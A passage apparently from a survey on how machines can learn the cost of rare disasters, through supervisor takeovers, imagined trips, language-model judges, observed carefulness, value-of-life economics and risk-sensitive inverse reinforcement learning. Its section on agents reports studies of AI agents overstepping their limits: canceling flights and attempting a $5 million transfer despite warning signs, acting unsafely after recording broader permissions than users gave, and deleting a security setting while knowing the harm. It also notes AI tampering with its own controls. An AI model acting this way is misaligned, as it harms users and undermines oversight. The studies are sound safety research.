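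In this study, a takeover usually meant that the robot was stuck, but drivers often take over because of personal preference. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024) followed commuters for a week as they used a system that controls the car's speed, and recorded their reasons for taking over. The final dataset covers 17 drivers. Most takeovers adjusted the speed to the driver's wishes in situations without other traffic. For example, a driver might press the accelerator because the car slowed down too early for a speed limit. RLIF would record this takeover as −1, the same as one that kept the car out of the ravine. The drivers also took over regularly at particular curves but not at similar ones, so their takeovers did not follow a general rule about curves.

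In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) studied 20 people supervising software that carries out tasks on websites. They stepped in to correct errors, to enforce preferences they had not mentioned and to help with awkward pages. Some also stopped the software early to prevent mistakes, especially ones they could not undo. These early stops are the ones that matter for catastrophes, but a record of interventions alone does not distinguish them from the rest. Schwager and colleagues mention a classifier that can distinguish voluntary takeovers from those the car's design requires, which would help. Asking supervisors why they intervened would be more direct.

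### Applying one takeover to nearby states

When a driver takes over, the car's mistake has already begun and the danger is still ahead. Schwager and colleagues extend the driver's correction backward by up to three seconds to cover the driving that prompted it. They then average it with the car's original speed, because drivers tend to overreact as well as react late. In a simulator study with 43 people, the drivers were more satisfied and stepped in less often.

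In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), the system predicts where a simulated car will be over the next second if it keeps doing the same thing, and shows this path to a human supervisor before the car acts. If the path ends in a crash, she takes over. The learner is then trained as if she would prefer her action to the car's, both at the current position and at the next few predicted ones. This provides training examples from positions near the crash without the car ever reaching them.

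With a real person supervising, this method completed 76 percent of test drives after 10,000 steps of training, and the person controlled the car for 29 percent of those steps. The best rival method completed 46 percent, and behavior cloning from 20,000 steps of ordinary human driving completed none. Cai and colleagues got the best results by extending each correction over four predicted positions, or 0.4 seconds. Over longer stretches, the assumption that the correction still applies fails, because a sharp turn that is correct now may be wrong half a second later. The extra examples only repeat the supervisor's preference for one action over another, so they add no information about how bad the crash would have been.

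Previews give supervisors more time as well. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) showed people a robot arm's planned movements in a headset so that they could step in before an error. On four real tasks, such as putting a carrot in a pot, the resulting policies had higher average success rates than those from a standard method in which people react to what they see the robot do. The averages were 70.3 percent versus 44.0 percent for one type of policy and 76.9 percent versus 57.8 percent for another.

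### When the supervisor does nothing

Most of these methods also learn from the times when the supervisor does not intervene. Expert Intervention Learning treats the driving at those times as good, the Blocker learns that the actions she allows are safe, and Jiang and colleagues treat a plan as accepted when she lets go of the controls. The more dangers she would have reacted to, the more a learner can conclude when she does not intervene.

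Suppose that 1 bend in 100 hides a danger, and the supervisor does not step in as the car goes round a bend. If she reacts to 90 percent of dangers, the chance that this bend is dangerous falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. If she reacts to only 10 percent of them, it falls to 0.9 percent. Guo and colleagues found that some people do supervise in the second way. They left this "hands-off" group, who rarely stepped in at any point, out of the data when they trained a model to predict interventions.

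A supervisor's repeated silence is better evidence of safety than a single silence if she misses dangers through passing lapses, because each trip gives her another chance to notice. Her repeated silence adds no evidence if she cannot recognize the danger at all. For example, a supervisor who doesn't know that the bridge on the forest track is rotten won't intervene on any crossing. The safe crossings are themselves evidence that the bridge will hold, but ruling out a small risk takes thousands of them.

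*Physical AI* warns that fewer interventions do not necessarily mean a robot has improved, since its failures may have risen. Successes can also mislead, because a supervisor who steps in may finish the task herself. The survey recommends recording who was in control at each moment, what prompted the takeover and how the attempt ended.

Some dangers leave even an attentive supervisor no time to act. Saunders and colleagues could slow their games down to give the supervisor more time, which is impossible with a car sliding toward a ravine. A one-second preview helps only if the car can stop within a second. When the decisive mistake is setting out on a mountain road in snow, the supervisor has to object before the trip starts and before the car has done anything that looks wrong, so she has to judge a trip that nobody has made.

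## Learning about disasters from descriptions

People are good at judging things they have never seen, as a supervisor does when she objects to a trip before it starts. No village driver has gone over the edge of the mountain road, but they all know a fall would be terrible, because they have heard about accidents and can picture the drop. Their log doesn't contain this judgement, but a machine could ask them for it.

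Questions avoid most of the obstacles that make the log uninformative. The ravine doesn't have to be within reach, no driver has to slip, and the questioner can set the odds. Amin and Singh's experiment, which offered demonstrators a gamble on the worst state, needed a real ravine, but a question only has to describe one. Suppose a driver says that she would refuse the mountain road at a 1 in 50,000 chance of a fall but accept it at 1 in 500,000. The road saves 10 units, so her two answers place her loss from a fall between 500,000 and 5 million units without any driving.

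### Labeling imagined trips

A machine that has data only from the long road has no reason to query a user about a ravine. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents ReQueST, an algorithm that generates its own queries. It first trains a generative model on records of movement through an environment, so that it can produce new, plausible runs. A user labels each step of these runs "good", "unsafe" or "neutral", and a group of neural networks learns to predict the labels. This cycle repeats until the user is satisfied with the predictions. An agent then acts in the real environment for the first time, planning for the highest predicted reward.

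ReQueST searches for four kinds of runs to show the user. The first two are runs on which the networks' predictions differ and runs unlike any that the user has labeled. The third is runs that the networks rate very highly, because an agent would exploit any mistake in those ratings. The fourth is runs that the networks rate worst, which add dangerous examples that ordinary behavior rarely produces. In a car-racing video game, leaving out the fourth kind hurt performance the most.

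The clearest test was a simple navigation task in which a point moves across a square map toward a goal and must avoid a trap. It started in the corner far from the trap during training, but in the opposite corner during testing, where it had to go around the trap. Two baseline methods got user feedback only on places they reached from the training start, so they detected none of the unsafe states, and their agents crashed in 75 percent of test runs. ReQueST detected all of the unsafe states without visiting any of them, and its agent never entered the trap.

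Reddy and colleagues designed this task as a sanity check, and its setup favored freely inventing situations to ask about. They hand-coded the movement rule instead of learning it, let each question place the point anywhere on the map, and used a program that knew the true rewards in place of a human user. Imagined runs help when the machine will later visit places missing from its data, but when the test started in the same corner as the training, ReQueST did no better than the baselines.

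*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma et al., 2022) replaced the simulated user with real people. The agent collects apples on a platform and can fall off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the platform while trying not to fall, and a network learned from their recordings to predict what the agent would see after any series of actions. Contractors then spent 10 hours watching clips the network generated and drawing a curve to show how good or bad each moment was.

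An agent trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm fell more than 900 times, even at best, before it learned to stay on the platform. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all caused by contractors' mistakes during exploration. Removing the recorded falls from the training data made no significant difference to the agent's safety. This makes sense because contractors were told to mark the approach to the edge as bad, so the network never had to show a fall. The safer ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent ate all three.

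In both studies, the designers decided how bad the unsafe states were. Reddy and colleagues converted "good" to a reward of 1 and "unsafe" to −10 in the navigation task, but used 10 and −1 in the racing game. One unsafe step cancelled ten good steps in the first task and a tenth of a good step in the second. Rahtz and colleagues limited the curves to a range from −1 to 1 and added a programmed bonus of 100 for eating an apple, because an agent that followed the curves alone would have stood next to an apple forever. A contractor who thought a fall was a thousand times worse than missing an apple could not express that.

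### Language models as judges of danger

People can label only a limited number of clips. Language models have been trained on far more text about disasters than any driver will ever read, so designers can ask them instead. Developers already test this knowledge. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) describes a benchmark whose scenarios come from hospital injury reports. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a report on Google's robot models, one of the benchmark's questions is how severe the most likely injury from an action would be.

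*DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) used such models to train a simulated car. One network scores how closely an overhead view of the traffic matches each of two sentences, "the road is clear with no car accidents" and "two cars have collided with each other on the road". When a detector spots a person, bicycle, motorcycle or animal, a larger model examines three successive camera images and writes a description of the risk, which also feeds into the reward. The finished policy drives without any of these models.

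To find out whether this reward could discourage crashes by itself, Huang and colleagues removed the collision penalty. Hitting a car ended the run, but hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcycle did not. They compared their method with ChatScene-PPO, which uses a hand-written reward for smooth driving, and with VLM-RL, their earlier method, which uses only the two fixed sentences.

| Method | Last 100 training runs with a hit on a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcycle | Such hits in all of training | Collisions per test run | Impact speed in tests | Test runs that reached the destination |
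|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene-PPO | 33% | 556 | 0.53 | 3.9 km/h | 47% |
| VLM-RL | 34% | 608 | 0.13 | 4.6 km/h | 40% |
| DriveVLM-RL | 27% | 476 | 0.20 | 0.7 km/h | 50% |

DriveVLM-RL usually braked before it hit anything, and the penalty made little difference. With the penalty, it had the same 0.20 collisions per test run and reached the destination 57 percent of the time. But the car still hit somebody in more than a quarter of its late training episodes, so it had learned only a weak aversion to hitting people. Its lead over the other methods is also uncertain, because the figure of 476 hits is an average of three training runs with a standard deviation of 176, which is larger than the gap to either of the other methods.

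VLM-RL's results show that wording matters a lot. Its sentences mention only collisions between cars. In training, it hit cars least often of the three methods but hit pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles most often.

### Rankings and prices

Language models are fairly reliable at ranking disasters by severity. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an older open model, to pick the more severe harm in every pair from a list of 18. A single severity scale predicted 98 percent of its choices, and the order broadly matched the stakes, from short delays up to 100 deaths.

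They then made the model choose between doing a harm and giving up a goal, which requires an exchange rate between the two. When they moved 94 of these choices from a bare question into a short fictional scenario, the order of the choices stayed largely the same, with a rank correlation of 0.69, but the exchange rate changed. The model's log-odds of choosing the harm fell by about 7.5, so a harm it would have chosen half the time in the bare question was now chosen about once in 1,900 times. The form of the answer also affected the choice. In the same scenarios, the model chose the harm 48 percent of the time when it described its next action in a sentence and 74 percent of the time when it had to issue a command to a software tool.

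Asking a language model for a number doesn't reliably show how much worse a disaster is than a minor loss. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how good or bad models rated gains and losses between £0.20 and £12. The ratings grew in proportion to the amount raised to a power between 0.01 and 0.37, depending on the model, so a loss 60 times larger was rated only 1.04 to 4.5 times as bad. A machine that took such ratings literally would greatly underestimate how much worse a fall is than a late arrival.

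Prices in money can err in the other direction. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) compares how people and language models vote on a tax to benefit a watershed. For one version of the program, the votes implied an average willingness to pay of $316 a year for people, $1,155 for Claude Sonnet 5 and $1,623 for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Haiku 4.5's votes didn't depend significantly on the price. However, the people and the two newer models all valued a local watershed more than a distant one.

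One way around the problem is to derive costs from comparisons. In *UtilityBench* (2026), language models pick the most and least consequential of four errors at a time. A statistical model turns the picks into scores, and a formula turns the scores into costs. But the scores measure how consistently the language models rank one error above another. If they all rank a death above a dent and a dent above a scratch, we can't tell from the picks alone that the first gap is bigger.

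People's answers have weaknesses too. A driver has no experience of how a 1 in 50,000 risk differs from a 1 in 500,000 risk, and nothing happens to her if she answers carelessly. A rough estimate can still be useful. If she puts the loss at 500,000 units and is wrong by a factor of five, the machine will still avoid the original mountain road, because any loss above 10,000 units rules out that trip.

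### Whether agents act on what they can describe

A language model that describes a danger correctly may still cause it when using software tools to carry out a task. In *ManagerBench* (2025), models avoided harm more often in scenarios that people rated as more severe, but many still put operational goals first.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. In one task of each pair, the agent should do the job. The other task differs by a single change that makes acting wrong, such as a contradictory instruction, so the agent should refuse or ask. On average, the agents passed 80.6 percent of the tasks where they should act and 59.1 percent of those where they should refuse or ask. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5 percent of pairs.

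The agents were no more careful when a mistake would have changed something than when the task only called for a report. They correctly held back in 58.5 percent of cases where a mistake would have changed something and 61.8 percent of cases that only called for a report. Seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

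In some of these failures, the agent missed the problem rather than ignored it, since many of the changes are gaps or contradictions in the instructions, not obvious dangers. But where the warning sign appeared only during the work, a tool's output had already shown it in 74 percent of the failures, and the agent went ahead anyway.

Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, found that agents can also learn not to ask. Each agent first did small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent wrote a note for later sessions. In a new session with this note, it faced one of 300 simulated high-stakes tasks in which it should have asked the user or run a check before acting. A language model rated the stakes on a ten-point scale, with a median of 2 for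 the chores and 9 for the later tasks.

Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in less than 1 percent of cases. With notes, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66 to 81 percent and Opus 4.7 in 35 to 58 percent, depending on the type of task. The notes came only from coding, but they raised the rates about as much in everyday tasks. One cause was that 93 percent of the notes recorded a broader permission than the user had given. Full transcripts of the chores, which keep the original context, also raised the rates, to between 10 and 60 percent.

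The near-zero rates without notes suggest that these two models could recognize the danger, but that the remembered preference overrode that recognition. In the village, somebody would tell the machine to stop asking before it fetched the bread, and it would later drive up the mountain in the snow without asking. The agents in earlier sections that defer to a mentor depend on asking in unfamiliar situations, and a habit of not asking would remove that protection.

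Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, recorded a more direct case. They falsely blamed agents for faults in work they had done correctly, and the worst-performing model damaged its work in 60 percent of runs. One agent worked out that deleting a security setting would cut off encrypted access to a website, then deleted it. Using a language model only as a judge during training, as Huang and colleagues did, avoids relying on the model to refrain from actions it predicts will cause harm, but the policy can then be only as cautious as the judge's scores make it.

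### Dangers that nobody describes

Questions can cover only outcomes that the questioner or the machine can come up with. Huang and colleagues' detector calls the larger model for any of 11 kinds of object, which include bears and giraffes but not fallen rocks. A benchmark made from hospital reports covers only injuries that have already happened.

A generative model has the same limit, because it produces runs by extending its data. Rahtz and colleagues' network could show the platform's edge because careful people had walked near it. The researchers contrast this with a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. Almost nothing lies between a safe grip and a broken cup, and recordings of careful carrying contain no moment that looks like the start of a drop. The researchers suggest practicing with plastic cups, in the hope that the network will apply what it learns to porcelain.

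A person who judges imagined trips, like a supervisor who can take the wheel, can flag only the dangers she recognizes. Reddy and colleagues doubt that users could judge long sequences of decisions, such as those needed to manage a city's public transit or a course of drug treatments. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future AI systems may tamper with their own controls in ways people can't recognize.

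## Estimating the cost of a disaster from how careful people are

Someone asked about an imagined fall may answer carelessly because answering takes little effort, whereas being careful takes time and effort. A person carrying plastic cups downstairs walks normally, but with a sleeping baby in her arms she holds the rail and feels for each step. She will probably reach the bottom safely both times, so the two trips would differ in a record of how she moved but not in a record of accidents.

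Hanslope and Aitchison base their method on this difference. A learner that can observe how much extra effort people make to avoid a loss can estimate the size of that loss.

The village log contains no such signal because the drivers never go near the ravine. Suppose instead that the village has widened the mountain road and the drivers use it. They drive through puddles at full speed and slow to a crawl at the bend above the ravine. Nobody falls, but their speed at the bend shows how much time they will give up to avoid falling.

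### What a chosen level of care reveals

In Hanslope and Aitchison's model, a person chooses a carefulness level c for every move. The move goes wrong with probability 2⁻ᶜ, so each extra level halves the chance of a slip. Each level adds a fixed loss k. If D is the expected loss from a slip, the expected total loss from a move at level c is kc + D/2ᶜ.

Suppose she chooses level c. One level lower would have saved k but doubled the chance of a slip, adding D/2ᶜ to her expected loss. She turned that down, so D is at least k × 2ᶜ. One level higher would have cost another k but halved the chance of a slip, cutting her expected loss by D/2ᶜ⁺¹. She turned that down too, so D is at most k × 2ᶜ⁺¹.

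With k equal to 1, a person who chooses level 8 slips once in 256 moves, and her choice implies that D is between 256 and 512. The two bounds differ by a factor of two because each level halves the risk. If each level cut the risk by a fifth, the factor would be 1.25.

Unlike plain avoidance, a demonstrator's level of care can give an upper bound on the cost of a disaster. If she could have been more careful but decided it wasn't worth the trouble, the disaster can't be bad enough to justify the extra care. If she already takes the most care available, her choice gives only a lower bound, as avoidance does.

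A slightly random demonstrator hardly ever reveals a very large loss, but a careful one reveals it on every move. A loss 1,000 times larger raises her level of care by only about 10. However, small errors in reading that level cause large errors in the estimated loss. A learner that reads level 11 as level 8 will underestimate the loss by a factor of eight.

D is the loss from a slip, which may not end in a fall. If only one slip in four sends the car over the edge and the others do no harm, the loss from a fall is four times D. The learner needs to know the dynamics near the edge to make this correction.

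### The cliff experiment

Hanslope and Aitchison tested the idea on their cliff grid, where the baseline method had badly underestimated the penalty for falling. They gave the simulated expert 14 carefulness levels to choose from and recorded the level it chose for each move. This time they used 100 runs instead of 10,000. One of the two researchers also played ten games in place of the simulated expert. They found that the carefulness signals let inverse reinforcement learning distinguish catastrophic outcomes from merely undesirable ones.

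The human test is small, and the player had helped design the model and so knew that each level of care halved the risk. Most people don't know the odds that precisely when they slow down. The learner also received the levels directly. Hanslope and Aitchison leave inferring care from something observable, such as speed, to future work. This would be harder because people also slow down when they are tired, lost or enjoying the view.

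The penalty that the method returns depends partly on a limit the programmer sets. Hanslope and Aitchison limited rewards to a maximum of 1,000 and set λ, the penalty on large rewards, to zero. As the earlier example of Ng and Russell's method showed, when λ is zero, a learner that looks for the widest margin returns the largest loss allowed whenever the demonstrations put no upper bound on that loss.

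How much this matters depends on the level the demonstrator chooses. At level 8, with k equal to 1, the limit of 1,000 has no effect, because only losses between 256 and 512 fit that choice. A learner that looks for the widest margin would estimate the loss at about 341, where level 8 beats levels 7 and 9 by the same amount. If level 8 were the highest available, the same learner would return 1,000, or a million if the programmer had set the limit there.

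The limit can also be too low. A penalty of 1,000 justifies only level 9, so it can't explain a person who chooses level 12, which implies a loss of at least 4,096. The method can therefore show that the cliff is far worse than anything else on the grid, but it measures the loss only if the demonstrator stops short of the top level and the true loss is below the limit. A designer can at least see from the log when people keep choosing the top level, and can then offer more levels, although a driver who has already slowed to walking pace can't slow down much more.

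### The value of a statistical life

Economists have estimated the price of risk from people's choices since at least the 1970s. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This is the cost of the precaution divided by the risk it removes, and the same calculation can estimate a disaster's cost from how careful people are to avoid it.

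*Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life* (Ashenfelter and Greenstone, 2002) studies a case in which whole states made such a choice. In 1987 the US government let states raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles per hour, and 40 did. The study covers the 21 of them with complete data. Speeds rose by about 2 miles per hour and fatality rates by roughly 35 percent, so drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each life lost. At the average hourly wage, that time was worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, with a sampling error of around a third.

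This figure is an upper bound because the states accepted the risk, so they must have valued a life at no more than the time gained per life lost. A further model used the differences between states that did and didn't raise the limit to estimate the value itself. Its estimates were generally below $1.54 million but very imprecise.

The inference also needs assumptions about the people who made the choice. Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004), in *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life*, assume that legislators knew the likely effect on deaths and voted roughly as a typical driver would have wanted. They find this plausible because a widely circulated 1984 report had described the trade-off, and because no state that raised its speed limit later reversed the decision.

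Ashenfelter and Greenstone's 2004 paper also describes a problem with learning from careful people. In the raw records, speed and deaths are almost uncorrelated, which would suggest that driving faster adds no risk. The likely reason is that drivers slow down in bad weather or on dangerous roads, so the slow trips are the ones that would otherwise have been deadliest. The paper avoids this problem by using the change in the law, which altered speeds for a reason unrelated to the danger of a particular road. Measured this way, 10 percent more deaths went with 1 to 1.1 percent less travel time.

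A machine that learned from the village drivers could make the same mistake. It needs an estimate of how much risk each level of care removes, and Hanslope and Aitchison's model assumes that each level halves the risk. If the machine instead estimated this from a log in which drivers slow down at dangerous bends, it might wrongly conclude that care does not reduce risk.

### How later work changed the estimate

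Ashenfelter and Greenstone's 2004 paper weakens confidence in any single estimate. Its state-by-state estimates of the value of the time saved per death ranged from −$1.12 million in Arkansas to $9.71 million in Wisconsin, and only three of the 21 were statistically significant. The weighted average of all 21 was $1.14 million. The average of the three significant ones, which journals would have been most likely to publish, was $2.31 million.

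*What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?* (Van Benthem, 2015) uses more detailed data on speeds, crashes, air pollution and births in California, Oregon and Washington. It compares similar highways within a state, rather than states as different as New Jersey and Iowa. Raising the limit by 10 miles per hour increased speeds by 3 to 4 miles per hour and fatal accidents by 34 to 60 percent. It also increased air pollution near the roads and fetal deaths.

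The next table shows the highest value of a statistical life at which the 1987 increase would have been worthwhile in Oregon and Washington. Each row adds a cost to those above it.

| Costs counted | Upper bound (millions of 2006 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Fatal crashes | 5.08 |
| Non-fatal crashes | 3.70 |
| Fuel and climate damage | 2.78 |
| Infant and fetal health | 1.96 |
| Adult health | 0.87 |

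The legislators' decision is the same in every row. If they considered only fatal crashes, they valued a life at no more than $5.08 million. If they considered everything in the table, the upper bound is less than a fifth of that. The last figure is the least certain, because the estimates for adult health come from other research and scientists dispute them. Legislators in 1987 may not have thought about fetal deaths at all, in which case we can't infer from their votes how much they minded them.

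The value of time matters just as much, because it serves as k. Ashenfelter and Greenstone used the average wage, but van Benthem cites an estimate that driving time is worth 54 percent of the wage. At that rate, the bound of $1.54 million would fall to about $830,000.

Governments use much higher numbers. The method in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) yields $14.2 million for 2025, several times the speed-limit bound even after adjusting for inflation. According to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026), the Environmental Protection Agency has stopped putting a dollar value on the lives saved by cutting fine particles and ozone, because it considers its earlier figures too uncertain. Estimates for this one kind of loss still differ by a factor of ten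 or more, despite decades of research and good records of both the choices and the deaths.

### Perceived danger

The doctoral thesis *Catastrophic events in robotics and climate* (Hanslope, 2026) describes an expert's carefulness as depending on how likely she thinks a catastrophe is. Any wrong beliefs she has about this therefore mislead a learner, as they do under plain avoidance. In the model, a person who thinks slips are eight times as likely as they are will choose three levels more care than the true odds justify, so the learner's estimate of her loss will be eight times too large.

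Ignorance of a danger does more harm here, because it produces a false upper bound on how bad the disaster would be. If a driver crosses a rotten bridge at normal speed because she doesn't know it is rotten, a learner that assumes she knows the odds will infer that a collapse would hardly matter to her.

Killeen (2025), in *A New Experimental Method for Estimating Demand for Non-market Goods*, measured what motorcycle taxi passengers in Nairobi believed about risk instead of assuming that they knew the odds. Few passengers there wear helmets. Some participants received no information about risk, and others read an estimate that helmets cut the risk of death by either 42 or 70 percent. All then stated how likely a helmet was to save their life and made choices between a helmet and cash. The randomly assigned information shifted their beliefs, so Killeen could measure how much demand for helmets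 changed with perceived risk.

The estimated value of a statistical life was $224, with a 95 percent confidence interval from $34 to $429. Two common methods that use actual risks gave results outside the range that the new method supports. Passengers' beliefs often didn't match the facts. They reported twice the risk if it had rained on the day of the survey. Those who knew an accident victim thought a fatal accident more likely, but frequent riders, who faced more danger, did not.

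The $224 is about 5 percent of the passengers' annual income, and money they spend on a helmet can't go to food or rent, so the figure doesn't mean that they hardly cared whether they lived. The OECD's *Mortality risk valuation in policy assessment* calls income perhaps the most important determinant of the value of a statistical life. A machine that learns from drivers faces an equivalent problem because k differs between people. A courier who loses four times as much by slowing down will choose two fewer levels of care than a driver with time to spare, even if a fall would be equally bad for both. If the machine assumes the same k for both, it will estimate that a fall is only a quarter as bad for the courier.

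How careful people are also depends on who would be harmed. Van Benthem assumes that a driver considers her own risk but not the harm she does to others, and calculates that driving faster was worthwhile for anyone who valued her own life at $6.02 million or less. That threshold falls to $0.87 million when every cost to other people is included. A machine that estimated the cost of a crash from such a driver's speed would learn how much she minds being hurt, and would undervalue the harm to everyone else on the road.

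### From small risks to ruin

Each of these estimates comes from small risks. If someone pays $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, her value of a statistical life is $10 million. At that rate she would accept a 50 percent chance of dying for $5 million, but she would probably refuse, because each dollar of a large sum is worth less to her and she can't spend the money if she is dead. Killeen warns against using the helmet figure to value treatments that greatly reduce the risk of death, because people may be willing to pay more per unit of risk when the risk is large.

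A machine on the mountain road mostly faces small risks, and for those it should use an estimate of the loss from a fall that is based on how people handle small risks. The estimate becomes unreliable when the machine applies it to a choice unlike any its demonstrators made, such as whether to drive an icy road with a 1 in 5 chance of a fall. Care near a drop may reflect a dislike of gambles as well as the size of the loss, and the level of care alone can't show how much each contributes.

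Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, uses the value placed on avoiding small risks to estimate how much to spend on avoiding a much larger one. US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, which implies that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. That is more than a year of GDP per person. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, the model justifies spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI, even if it gives no weight to future generations. Jones starts with a value for the loss and derives how careful a society should be, the reverse of Hanslope and Aitchison's calculation.

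To estimate the value of a loss from how careful a society is, we would need a record of societies choosing how much to spend against known risks of that size. The Covid-19 pandemic is probably the closest example. Jones estimates that the United States effectively gave up about 4 percent of GDP, through reduced economic activity, to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. If that sacrifice had removed the whole risk, the implied value of a life would be about 13 years of GDP per person, whereas $10 million is more than 100 years' worth. The two figures would agree if the sacrifice had removed only about an eighth of the risk. We can't tell whether it did without an estimate of how many people would have died otherwise. Also, no single decision-maker chose to spend the 4 percent.

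Even that much evidence is missing for a disaster that has never happened. People disagree about how likely it is and what any precaution would achieve, and only some of them pay for prevention that benefits everyone. A society may spend almost nothing on prevention because few people believe the danger is real, or because each country expects another to pay. A learner that treated this low spending as a considered choice would set a low upper bound on the loss, just as it would for the driver who crosses the rotten bridge at normal speed.

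## Inferring risk aversion from demonstrations

Dividing what people give up for a precaution by the risk it removes gives the size of the loss only if they weigh the odds correctly. Suppose a village driver will give up exactly 10 units of time to escape a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fall. Her log would look the same whether she considers a fall 10,000 units worse than a safe arrival and weighs the chance correctly, or considers it only 1,000 units worse and treats the chance as 1 in 100.

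The predictions differ once the odds change. If a fall were certain, the driver who minds it more would give up 10,000 units to avoid it, while the driver who exaggerates small chances would give up 1,000. Amin and Singh's gambles have the same problem, because the loss of 500,000 units they seemed to reveal shrinks to 50,000 if the driver treats a 1 in 50,000 chance as 1 in 5,000.

### Models of risk aversion

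Risk aversion means avoiding a gamble more strongly than its average outcome warrants. A person who cares only about the average is risk-neutral.

The oldest model of risk aversion uses a utility function U(x), the value to a person of a total outcome x. The person picks the option with the highest expected utility, E[U(x)]. If U flattens as x grows, a loss lowers utility more than an equal gain raises it. Suppose U(x) = √x, and a driver has 5,000 units and would lose them all in a fall. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a fall multiplies her expected utility by 0.999. Since 0.999² × 5,000 is about 4,990, this risk is as bad for her as losing about 10 units for certain.

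Another model distorts the probabilities instead of the outcomes. A distortion function w turns the probability p of a loss L into a weight w(p), which rises from 0 to 1 as p does. The person will give up as much as w(p) × L to avoid the risk. With w(p) = p^(2/3), a probability of 1 in 1,000 is weighted as 1 in 100.

Coherent risk measures come from finance. Such a measure, ρ, turns an uncertain cost Z into the certain cost that the person finds equally bad, and it satisfies four rules. If one cost is never lower than another, its ρ is at least as high. Adding a fixed amount to Z adds the same amount to ρ(Z). Doubling every possible value of Z doubles ρ(Z). The ρ of two gambles taken together is never higher than the sum of their separate ρ values.

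The best-known example is the average of the worst outcomes. For a cost that varies continuously, it is

CVaR_α(Z) = E[Z | Z ≥ v],

where v is the level that the cost exceeds with probability α. With α = 1 it is the ordinary average. With α = 0.1, a driver looks only at the worst tenth of trips. In 1,000 trips on the mountain road, the worst 100 include one fall, so a loss of 1,000 units counts as 10.

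Any coherent risk measure can also take the form

ρ(Z) = max E_q[Z], over all q in P.

Here q is a set of odds for the possible outcomes, and the risk envelope P contains all the odds that the person guards against. She acts as if the worst odds in P were true. This model also covers people who don't know the odds. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 in unknown proportions. People prefer to draw from the first urn whether red or black wins a prize. No single guess about the second urn explains both choices. But a person who allows for anything from 40 to 60 red balls in it plans for only 40 winning balls whichever color wins, so she prefers the first urn, which has 50.

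The table shows four drivers who each give up 10 units to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fall. The right-hand columns show the most each would give up at other odds.

| How the driver judges risk | Loss from a fall | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average outcome | 10,000 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Utility √x | 5,000 | 10 | 100 | 950 | 3,750 |
| Chance p counts as p^(2/3) | 1,000 | 10 | 46 | 215 | 630 |
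| Average of the worst 10 percent | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A log with varied odds would soon make it possible to identify the driver who distorts the probabilities. But choices about risks of 1 in 10 or less cannot distinguish the risk-neutral driver from the one who considers only the worst 10 percent of outcomes, although the losses they assign to the catastrophe differ by a factor of ten.

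### How choices narrow the risk envelope

In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017), Singh, Lacotte and colleagues extend earlier work by Majumdar and colleagues to infer a person's risk envelope, the set of odds she guards against, from her behavior. The learner starts with an envelope that contains every possible set of odds. Suppose it is given a loss of 1,000 units for a fall and observes a driver taking the mountain road to save 10 units. If she were guarding against any chance of a fall above 1 in 100, she would have avoided the road, so the learner removes all those chances from the envelope. If she had refused the road, the learner would have removed nothing and inferred only that the envelope includes some chance of at least 1 in 100.

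For continuous choices, such as how hard to brake, the learner uses the fact that braking slightly more or less would not have helped. From this it calculates the highest cost the driver could have been expecting and rules out all odds under which her expected cost would have been higher. In a simulation with three possible outcomes, about 20 choices brought the estimated envelope close to the true one. The estimate always contains the true envelope, so any error makes it too cautious.

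If the learner doesn't know the cost either, the weights on its features are confounded with the probabilities of outcomes. Expected cost is a sum of weights multiplied by probabilities, and behavior constrains only these products. Singh and colleagues estimate the products first, then separate the weights from the probabilities using the fact that each set adds up to 1. This worked well in a simulation with 200 choices, but they have no guarantee that it works in general.

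Inferring risk aversion can fail on the mountain road. If the weight on a fall matters only in the one outcome where the car falls, and the travel time is the same in every outcome, then behavior depends only on the weight multiplied by the chance of a fall. The learner can't tell a weight of 10,000 with a 1/1,000 chance from a weight of 1,000 with a 1/100 chance.

### Following an erratic driver

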